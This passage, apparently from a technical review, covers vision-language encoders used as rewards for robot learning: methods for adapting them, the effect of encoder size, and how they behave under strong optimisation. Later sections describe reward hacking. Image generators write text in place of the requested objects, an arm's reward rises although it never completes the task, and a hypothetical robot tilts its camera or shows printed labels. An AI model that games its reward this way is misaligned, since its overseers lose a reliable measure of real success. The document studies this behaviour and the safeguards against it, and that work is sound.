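$$\beta\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o),r(o_1^+),\dots\big)-(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o),r(o_1^-),\dots\big)$$

Here std is the standard deviation and β is 0.5. Images marked + should get the same score as *o*, and those marked − should get different scores. In CartPole, the + image is the mirror image of *o* and the − image is *o* turned upside down.

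The smoothness loss makes the score change in proportion to the physical state *s* over a window of steps:

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\frac{|\tilde r_i-\tilde r_j|}{\|\tilde s_i-\tilde s_j\|+\epsilon}-1\right)^2$$

The tildes mean that each quantity is divided by its average over the window, and ε prevents division by zero. This loss needs the simulator's numerical state as well as images.

Neither loss specifies which direction is progress. Suppose a car passes through positions 1, 2 and 3 on its way to a goal farther right. The smoothness loss is practically zero whether the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The invariance loss similarly rewards any difference between an upright and an upside-down pole. If the encoder starts out scoring the upside-down pole slightly higher, training can increase the error. Koussios and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help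 a model that doesn't understand the scene at all.

The table gives the EPIC distance to the true reward before and after SAFT. The correlations follow from the formula for EPIC distance.

| Task | Loss | EPIC distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Invariance | 0.43 → 0.28 | 0.63 → 0.85 |
| MountainCar | Smoothness | 0.31 → 0.23 | 0.81 → 0.89 |
| Arm reaching for a target | Invariance | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
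| Hand turning a cube | Invariance | 0.30 → 0.26 | 0.82 → 0.86 |

The encoder in the "before" figures had already learned from the true reward. Koussios and colleagues first trained the adapters to predict that reward, with 960 updates for CartPole and 4,320 for the cube, and stopped when an agent could roughly solve the task. They wanted to start with a middling model so that any improvement would be easy to measure. SAFT itself used no labels, but these results only show that it can refine a reward model already trained with them.

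They also ran SAFT on CLIP without this preparation. On CartPole, agents learned with SAFT but not with plain CLIP. This is better evidence for label-free adaptation, but CartPole has an exact mirror symmetry that few manipulation tasks share. The EPIC result for CartPole is also hard to interpret, because the true reward that Koussios and colleagues list penalises only how fast the pole turns, which a single image can't show.

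Half of the images for the EPIC comparison came from random behaviour and half from an agent trained on the true reward, so the sample may omit states that an agent would find by exploiting the adapted score. The training results partly address this concern, because agents learned faster on all four tasks with SAFT than with the same encoder left unchanged, though training took about twice as long (63 hours instead of 29 for the cube).

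Koussios and colleagues estimate that SAFT replaced between 670 and 13,516 human judgements of which of two images is better. They simulated these judgements and always paired consecutive frames, which look almost the same. With more varied pairs, a user might need to make far fewer judgements.

### Instructions found from three demonstrations

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, search for a better wording automatically and train no model in the process. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses Qwen3-VL, a generative model that watches a short video and answers whether the robot has completed the task. It is not an embedding encoder, but the search would work in much the same way for one:

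1. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive frames. A person labels whether the task is complete at each end point.
2. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the first model misjudged, and proposes a new instruction.
3. The program tests the new instruction on all the clips and keeps it if it does better.
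4. It repeats this 100 times from each of ten starting points and selects the best instruction.

The quality score is the share of unfinished clips judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips judged correctly, so false positives matter far more than missed successes. An instruction that always leads to the answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so it needs several starting points.

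In the task of moving a can into a bin, the original instruction gave false positives on 26.1% of unfinished clips and true positives on all finished ones. The best new instruction gave no false positives, but it gave true positives on only 68.8% of finished clips. In a task with a square nut, the false positive rate fell from 1.4% to zero, and the true positive rate fell from 33.3% to 6.7%. All these figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search.

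Some of the instructions describe the demonstrations more than the task. Two of the three instructions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which is not part of the task. Another instruction calls a blue stick red, and one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine depends on a green dot near the spout. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such instructions may stop working if the visual conditions change.

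The new instructions worked well within the same scene. In Meta-World, they raised agents' success rates by up to 40 percentage points. A real robot putting a lid on a pot did about as well with instructions based on ten demonstrations as with the true reward. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 points higher than with the original wording. The demonstrations used in the search contained no failed attempts, but the rewards were still accurate enough to learn from when agents failed during training. However, the agents received one yes-or-no reward per episode, so the results apply to detecting success, not partial progress.

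LIV proposes instead using a small set of captioned recordings from the target environment to train the encoder further with the pretraining loss. Unlike a new wording, this can change what the embeddings contain, but it can also overfit the encoder to one camera position or kitchen.

### Small layers and a ranking loss

Fu and colleagues propose FuRL to address misleading similarity rewards. They keep the image and text encoders frozen, add a two-layer network to each, and use the cosine similarity between the networks' outputs as the reward. FuRL requires a signal that marks each success.

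A ranking loss trains the added layers. If image *a* should score higher than image *b*, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;r(b)-r(a)+0.1\big)$$

Suppose an image with the gripper in its final position but the door still closed scores 0.35, and an image of the open door scores 0.30. The loss is 0.35 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.15. It falls to zero once the open door scores at least 0.10 more than the closed one.

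Some pairs combine an image from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt. Others contain two images taken ten steps apart in the same successful attempt, and the later image should score higher. Before the first success, FuRL ranks images from failed attempts by their distance to a goal image in the frozen encoder's embedding space, so any errors in that distance carry over to the layers.

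An agent stuck in front of an unopened door may never produce the success that the other pairs require. FuRL therefore trains a second agent on the true reward alone and alternates between the two agents within each episode. This relay ends once FuRL has collected 2,500 images from successful attempts.

Fu and colleagues compared these variants on the same ten Meta-World tasks as before, with fixed goals:

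| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| True reward only | 37% |
| True reward plus LIV, random untrained layers | 24% |
| True reward plus LIV | 28% |
| The same, with relay | 54% |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

FuRL with CLIP in place of LIV reached 70%, compared with 38% for the true reward plus raw CLIP similarity. Success rates for pressing a button and opening a drawer both rose from 0% to 80%. However, no version of FuRL could insert a peg or pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

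The relay accounts for 26 points of the 48-point gain over raw LIV similarity, and the trained layers account for the other 22. The relay improves the agent's exploration without changing the reward, so less than half of the gain comes from adapting the score. Fu and colleagues do not report results for a relay with no similarity reward, which would show how much exploration contributes by itself. Without the relay, FuRL failed completely at opening the door and pressing the button. Leaving out either stage of the ranking loss made learning slower or less consistent.

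The result with random layers gives another reason to doubt the raw similarity. Separate random layers for text and images scramble LIV's match between the sentence and the picture, but success fell only from 28% to 24%, a difference of two training runs out of fifty. That match therefore contributed very little in these tasks.

The gains were smaller when the goal position changed between attempts. Average success was 50% with the true reward alone, 57% with the relay and 65% with FuRL. Success at pushing an object to its goal fell from 80% to 6%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the arm sometimes hides the small object or the goal. They also used the same goal image for every goal position.

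### Hundreds or thousands of recordings

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, connect V-JEPA 2 to text. They keep both the video encoder and CLIP's text encoder frozen and train a small adapter on each, using successful recordings. For the first *t* steps of a recording with *T* steps, the loss is

$$\big(\cos(z_t,z_l)-t/T\big)^2$$

where *z*ₜ and *z*_l are the adapted embeddings of the video so far and of the instruction. The target is the share of time that has passed, so a pause counts as progress. Before this training, the two embedding spaces have no connection at all, so the method has no zero-shot version.

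Liufu and colleagues then use the scores to help label recordings for training a robot policy. For a failed recording, they compute one value *V*, its highest similarity to any successful recording, and give step *t* of *T* the label *V*(1 − *t*/*T*)³. If *V* is 0.8, the label is 0.41 a fifth of the way through and 0.10 halfway through. Even if the robot grasps a towel correctly halfway through a failed attempt, that step gets a low label, because the encoder affects only *V* and the rest of the formula depends only on time.

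On the real towel-folding task, in which a person disturbed the robot during each attempt, the policy succeeded in 70% of attempts with these labels and 20% without them. Both versions used the same recordings, and each result comes from about ten trials. The labels clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much the adapters contributed, because successful attempts and effective recoveries get a label of 1 and the mistakes before a recovery get 0, regardless of the embeddings.

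Myers, He and colleagues fine-tune CLIP itself in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (GRIF). Like Cui and colleagues' delta features, GRIF matches an instruction to the change between a starting image and a goal image, but it learns to represent this change instead of subtracting one image's embedding from the other's. Training moves each instruction closer to its own pair of images and away from other pairs.

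CLIP normally takes one image, so Myers and colleagues duplicate its first layer and halve the weights to let it take two. That layer computes weighted sums, so before fine-tuning the network in effect processes the average of the two images. Opening a drawer and closing it give the same average, so the network has to learn the difference from 7,000 recordings with instructions. A policy then learns to imitate the actions in these recordings and in 47,000 others without instructions.

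In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained on still more varied data, with recordings of robots and people from 24 sources. They adapted three copies of Qwen3-VL, one to compare two frames, one to estimate progress and one to detect completion. The progress labels again come from elapsed time, at eleven evenly spaced points from 0 to 1.

On held-out data, this training reduced the average error of the progress estimates from 0.378 to 0.302. That is still large, since always outputting 0.5 would give an average error of 3/11 ≈ 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven points. The rank correlation of the model that compares frames rose from 0.257 to 0.296.

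### Transfer to new tasks and new failures

Adaptation can teach a model to make finer distinctions in the tasks it trains on, or it can produce a score that also works for other tasks. Most of these experiments test only the first.

| Method | Data used for adaptation | What changes | Test beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT | Unlabelled attempts and a known regularity | Adapters inside the image encoder | No new task |
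| Demo2Reward | 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations | Wording only | New failures in the same scene |
| FuRL | Attempts with a success signal | Layers after both encoders | Varying goal positions in the same task |
| RePO-VLA | Hundreds of recordings | Adapters after both encoders, and the policy | No new type of failure |
| GRIF | 54,000 robot recordings, 7,000 with instructions | CLIP and the policy | 15 new instructions |
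| Large Reward Models | Recordings from 24 sources | Adapters, and for progress the vision encoder | Held-out simulated tasks |

GRIF provides direct evidence of transfer. It had the highest success rate of the five methods tested on 15 instructions absent from its labelled data. A policy that used frozen R3M embeddings of the goal image failed on all 15. Myers and colleagues think this was because the frozen embeddings couldn't adjust to language. But the R3M policy also didn't encode the starting image, so part of GRIF's advantage may come from representing the change between the starting image and the goal. The test measures a complete policy, not a progress score.

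Wu and colleagues used their models as rewards for robot policies on simulated tasks absent from the training data. All three models raised average success above the starting policy's, and the progress model helped most. A reward with a large average error can therefore still be useful if it tends to favour better actions, at least for a policy that already has some skill.

However, training on many robots does not guarantee transfer. Gumbsch and colleagues tested RoboReward, a version of Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on a large collection of robot data, on four Meta-World tasks. Agents trained with RoboReward never succeeded, while agents trained with the original Qwen3-VL sometimes did. RoboReward scores attempts from 1 to 5, so agents could receive reward for partial progress. This may have hurt them as much as the change of environment did.

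There is less evidence on new kinds of failure. RePO-VLA's simulated training data includes four errors: closing the gripper too early, losing hold of an object, reaching for the wrong position, and reaching at the wrong angle. The simulated test held the gripper open for 30 frames as the robot tried to grasp, which closely resembles losing hold of an object. Liufu and colleagues limit their claim to observed families of failures and exclude cases such as severe occlusion and misuse of a tool. FuRL avoids the problem during training because its layers keep learning from the agent's latest failures. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the finished score would remain reliable for a new agent that fails in other ways.

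FuRL also shows how a similarity score can become an ordinary learned reward model. Each set of layers serves one task with one sentence, so the text side always outputs the same vector at a given point in training. The reward then depends only on how the image layers, trained on successes and failures, transform the picture. The score can work even if the sentence doesn't describe the goal. A version of FuRL trained without the pretrained embeddings did worse than the full system but better than the true reward alone, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on the encoder's pretraining.

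A model trained on some tasks can still be used zero-shot on others. Wu and colleagues' models are zero-shot on a new task if their training data included nothing from that task or its environment. Even then, their success is evidence about reward models trained on robot data, not about encoders like CLIP used without further training.

Whether adaptation is worthwhile depends partly on what the user already has. Raw similarity needs no task data, but it failed as the only reward in Fu and colleagues' tests. A user with a success signal can train an agent without an encoder, so FuRL's benefit is only the improvement over that agent. For a user with only a few demonstrations, a search over wordings takes fewer resources and adds no computation while the agent learns.

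A stricter test of transfer would be to train FuRL's layers on nine of the ten Meta-World tasks and use them, unchanged, to compute the reward for the tenth. If they did no better on the tenth task than the raw similarity, the adaptation would be specific to the nine training tasks.

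## Encoder size and behaviour under strong optimisation

A user who has no task data to adapt an encoder can still switch to a larger one. In 2023, two groups reported that larger CLIP-type models gave better rewards, but later tests have been less consistent.

### Kneeling with four sizes of CLIP

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on one task, teaching the simulated humanoid to kneel. The EPIC distance between the models' scores and human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size reduced the distance by about the same amount. The researchers then trained agents with each model's score as the only reward, using two random seeds per model.

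| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

A steady improvement in the scores can cause a sudden jump in success, because an agent settles on the highest-scoring pose it can find. Suppose crouching scores 0.30 with each of four encoders, while kneeling scores 0.24, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.31 as the encoders get larger. The first three agents learn to crouch and the fourth learns to kneel. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have used the EPIC distance to predict the encoder size at which success would jump.

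The estimated time the humanoid spent kneeling also differed sharply between the two largest models, so the jump doesn't come only from the definition of success.

The sample of images may have hidden some of the smaller models' errors, because all the labelled images came from agents trained with the largest model. If a smaller model gave its highest score to an odd pose that those agents never tried, the pose would be missing from the sample and could not affect the EPIC distance.

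The models also differed in more than size. The smallest is one of the original CLIP models, with an older type of image network, and the other three are open versions trained on a different, public collection of captioned images. The jump occurred between two of the open versions, but there were only two training runs for each.

### Other comparisons of size

Baumli and colleagues tested models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on many goals in their simulated house. On a fixed set of recordings, larger models had higher precision (the share of rewarded images that really showed the goal) at a given recall (the share of goal images that earned a reward). Agents trained with the larger models also collected more true reward on goals held out from training. Here too, the models differed in more than size, because they used two types of image network.

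Neither comparison covers encoders from after 2023. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on raw similarity as a reward, although its agent is a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The model receives a caption and writes a program that makes a drawing from simple shapes. The reward is the cosine similarity between the drawing and the caption, rescaled from 0 to 1. In some runs, the reward also included the DINOv2 similarity between the drawing and a reference picture. After 750 training steps, a separate vision-language model answered questions about what the drawings showed.

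| Encoder that supplied the reward | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 54.5% |
| CLIP, larger | 57.1% |
| SigLIP, base | 59.6% |
| SigLIP, large | 58.9% |
| SigLIP base with the smallest DINOv2 | 59.5% |
| SigLIP base with the largest DINOv2 | 59.4% |

Scores rose by 2.6 points with the larger CLIP model and fell by 0.7 with the larger SigLIP model, while the size of DINOv2 made no real difference. The base SigLIP model did better than the larger CLIP model despite having fewer parameters. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, so differences of about a point may be noise. The language model's drawing ability may also have limited the results, in which case a better encoder could not have helped much.

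Generative models provide some evidence that larger reward models work better. *PromptEcho* (2026) trains an image generator with rewards from Qwen3-VL. Training with the 32-billion-parameter version gave the generator a net advantage in win rate of 26.8 points on a test with detailed captions, compared with 18.3 points for the 8-billion version. Training with the larger version also gave better results on three of four public measures. These rewards do not come from comparing embeddings, so the result doesn't apply directly to CLIP or SigLIP.

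Enlarging only the text network of an image-text encoder can make it worse. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained CLIP models with many combinations of network sizes. For most image networks, performance fell once the text network grew beyond a certain size. Some combinations matched a standard CLIP model while using up to 55% fewer parameters. The larger text networks spread the embeddings more evenly but matched images with their captions less closely. A text-goal score depends on that match, so the total number of parameters is a poor guide to the score's quality, though Char and colleagues did not test progress scores.

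### What size can correct

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a source of reward. But they expected some problems to remain, because a sentence may leave out part of what the user wants, and a model may generalise badly from it. They thought this risk would grow as tasks became more complex.

Fu and colleagues, in whose experiment the robot arm never touched the door, were less optimistic. They argued that greater capacity could reduce the errors in zero-shot scores but was unlikely to eliminate them, because the encoder has not been trained on the task. They did not test this by comparing encoders of different sizes.

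Both positions predict that larger encoders will improve but still make some errors. Which errors remain depends on their cause. A larger network may fix an error that occurs because the smaller one cannot represent a difference, such as that between crossed arms and ordinary standing, but it may preserve an error that comes from the training objective. For example, if people write "an open drawer" more often for half-open drawers than for fully open ones, a larger CLIP model should reproduce that pattern more faithfully.

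### Choosing the best of many candidates

Even if a larger encoder is more accurate on average, it may not be safer to optimise. Suppose a planner compares a number of candidate action sequences and picks the one with the highest score. Each score *S* is the candidate's true value *V* plus an independent error *E*, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of a candidate with score *s* is then

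$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s=\frac{s}{2}$$

The highest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54 on average. The scores have a variance of 2, so the best of ten candidates has an expected score of 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. For the best of 1,000 candidates, the expected score is 4.58 and the expected true value is 2.29. As the planner searches more candidates, it overestimates its choice by a larger amount, but the expected true value of that choice also rises.

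This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a second encoder scores 999 in 1,000 candidates exactly right and scores the remaining one too high by at least 10. One in eight of these errors exceeds 20, and one in a thousand exceeds 100.

| Number of candidates | True value of the choice, normal error | True value of the choice, rare large errors |
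|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | below 0.2 |

With ten candidates, there is a 1% chance that any has a large error, so the second encoder nearly always leads the planner to the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%. In those cases, the planner picks a candidate because of its error, and the candidate's true value averages close to 0, no better than a random choice. The other 37% of the time, the planner finds the best of 1,000, worth 3.24, so the average true value of its choice is about 0.37 × 3.24 = 1.2. With 10,000 candidates, at least one large error is almost certain, and nearly all the benefit of searching disappears.

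The second encoder nevertheless looks better by average accuracy. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the true values and an EPIC distance of 0.25, compared with 0.71 and 0.38 for the encoder with normal error. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen candidates would have a 37% chance of including no large errors, in which case the measured distance would be 0. If larger encoders mostly reduce the small, common errors, their EPIC distance will fall, but they will not be safer under strong optimisation.

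Real similarity scores can't contain an error of 100, as in this example, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. But the scores of ordinary frames against a sentence may occupy a narrow range. If they average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a misleading picture that scores 0.40 is ten standard deviations above the average, far enough to outscore ordinary frames.

The other difference is that progress has a limit, because a drawer can't move any further once it is shut. An agent that already shuts the drawer can raise its score further only by changing something else in the picture, such as where it leaves its arm, and this does no harm as long as the drawer stays shut. Maximising the score makes the agent fail only if some failure it can reach scores higher than every success it can reach. The humanoid that learned to kneel with the largest CLIP model apparently found no such failure.

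### Images and written words that mislead encoders

Researchers can adjust individual pixels to produce images that look meaningless to people but that CLIP matches closely to a caption of their choice. A robot that moves objects in front of a camera can't control the image this finely, so these examples show that misleadingly high scores exist but not that a robot would encounter them.

Written words are much easier to produce. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Captions often repeat the words in a picture, so recognising those words helps an encoder match images with captions. More training of the same kind could well make the encoder rely more on written words.

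Reinforcement learning can find this weakness on its own. In 2023, Black, Janner and colleagues introduced DDPO, a method that trains an image generator to maximise a reward. When they asked for a certain number of animals and used a vision-language model to provide the reward, the generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

Chen and colleagues took precautions against the same problem. They noted that a model can get a high CLIP reward by printing the caption in its drawing, so they set the reward to zero for any program that used text commands. They also removed pictures built around text from the training data. They don't report how often the model would have printed the caption without the ban.

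With printed text ruled out, strong optimisation improved the drawings, and the share of questions answered correctly rose from 32.5% before training to 59.6%. Chen and colleagues estimated that an early version of the model, taken after 30 training steps, would need between a million and a hundred million attempts per caption for its best drawing to match the similarity scores of later versions. The estimate extends a trend far beyond the number of drawings they made, but it suggests that a similarity reward can remain useful under far more optimisation pressure than a planner with a few hundred candidates applies.

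Counting got worse late in training, however. A judge model rated each drawing from 0 to 100 on whether it contained the right number of each object. The average rating fell from 64.2 at step 360 to 52.4 at step 780, although similarity to the captions was still rising. The average varied between checkpoints but never exceeded 60 after step 510.

One possible reason is that the model increasingly added unrequested details, such as waves and a surfer in a beach scene. These details make a drawing look more like the photographs that usually go with the caption, but they can also make the number of objects wrong, which CLIP-type encoders are poor at detecting. The choice of encoder also affected the style of the drawings. The model used plain reds and blues when CLIP supplied the reward, and greyer colours with SigLIP.

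### Rising rewards without success

In 2026, Gumbsch and colleagues found a more complete failure with a robot arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The arm's only reward came from Qwen3-VL, using the original instruction before any search for a better wording. Over five training runs, the reward rose to a high level, but the arm never completed the task. Qwen3-VL's output often indicated success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

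The Qwen3-VL model they used has 8 billion parameters and is newer and larger than any of the CLIP models in the kneeling test. Their result shows that a large, recent model can still be easy to exploit, although they did not test similarity scores. Huang and colleagues found that agents trained with similarity rewards from fine-tuned encoders chased false positives in much the same way.

World models can be optimised against a visual score too. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes training models that generate videos of robots at work, using two general-purpose video-quality models as the reward. Some of the videos scored highly even though the robot failed its task. Unlike a real robot, a video generator can produce frames that break the laws of physics.

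### More capable agents

A more capable agent can reach more situations, so it can be more likely to find an encoder error even when the encoder is more reliable. Suppose an encoder gives a misleadingly high score to one situation in 1,000. If an agent can reach 100 situations, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them has a misleading score. If a better encoder makes this mistake in only one situation in 10,000, but a more capable agent can reach 10,000 situations, the chance rises to 63%. This calculation assumes that errors are scattered at random, but real errors probably cluster, for example in all views where the arm hides the gap above a drawer.

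Some agents can also change the picture without working on the task. The humanoid had a fixed camera and no objects to move, so it could affect the image only with its own body. A mobile robot with a camera on its wrist could tilt the camera until an open drawer looked shut, or switch off a lamp. If it could pick up printed cards, it could place the words "a shut drawer" in view. If the robot came across such a view once and got a high reward, ordinary reinforcement learning would make it more likely to do the same again, even if it knew nothing about how the encoder works.

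These examples are hypothetical, and giving an agent control over the camera doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Baumli and colleagues' agents could choose where to look in the simulated house, yet showed no reward hacking in the amount of training they received.

Greater capability can also make a similarity reward work better. An agent that can't open a door never receives the score for an open door, even if that score is the highest available, but a more capable agent might. Greater capability therefore does harm only when the situations the agent can newly reach include a failure that scores higher than every success. A user can't tell from the encoder's average accuracy whether they include such a failure.

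### Limits on search and independent checks

The simplest safeguard is to search less. In the example with rare large errors, stopping at 100 candidates would avoid most of the harm. A user who only needs to choose among a few recorded attempts gets this protection automatically. In other cases, it is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall. Finding that point requires some measure of real progress.

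Rocamonde and colleagues consider independent monitoring crucial for any practical use of these rewards. For each of five poses, their agent succeeded in all 100 episodes that a person watched. Its failure rate on those poses is probably below 3%, since an agent that failed 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100. But this estimate applies only to conditions like those in the episodes, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a new kitchen or with a loose camera.

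A second encoder could catch some of the first one's errors. If each encoder is wrong about one situation in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both are wrong about only one situation in a million. Among 10,000 candidates, the expected number of undetected errors then falls from 10 to 0.01. Real encoders are unlikely to be this independent. For instance, two encoders trained on captioned internet images may both respond to a printed label. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, might be a better check on CLIP in that case, although it needs a goal image.

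The second encoder's score also has to stay out of the reward to work as a check. Once a user adds it, the agent starts searching for situations that score well on both encoders. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in vision-language models trained to answer questions about safety in images. Adding a reward for evidence based on a noisy keyword search could introduce new shortcuts, while rewards that checked the meaning of the evidence helped reduce cheating.

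Another safeguard is to combine the similarity score with a true reward for success. How well this works depends on the weights. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 for finishing a task, plus the similarity score at each of 100 steps. If a wrong position scores 0.05 more than the right one, staying there for the whole episode adds 5 points, more than the reward for success. With the weight of 0.05 that Fu and colleagues used, the extra similarity adds only 0.25, so finishing the task gives a higher total. Potential-based shaping removes the conflict in theory, but an agent can still get stuck before its first success.

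A gate is stricter than a weighted sum. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* uses gates so that high scores for other qualities can't compensate for failure at the task. Chen and colleagues' ban on printed text is similar: a drawing that breaks the rule gets no reward, however well it matches the caption. To gate a robot's reward, the user needs a reliable way to detect failure without relying on the encoder that provides the reward. If the task is to close a drawer, this could be a switch that closes only when the drawer is fully shut.
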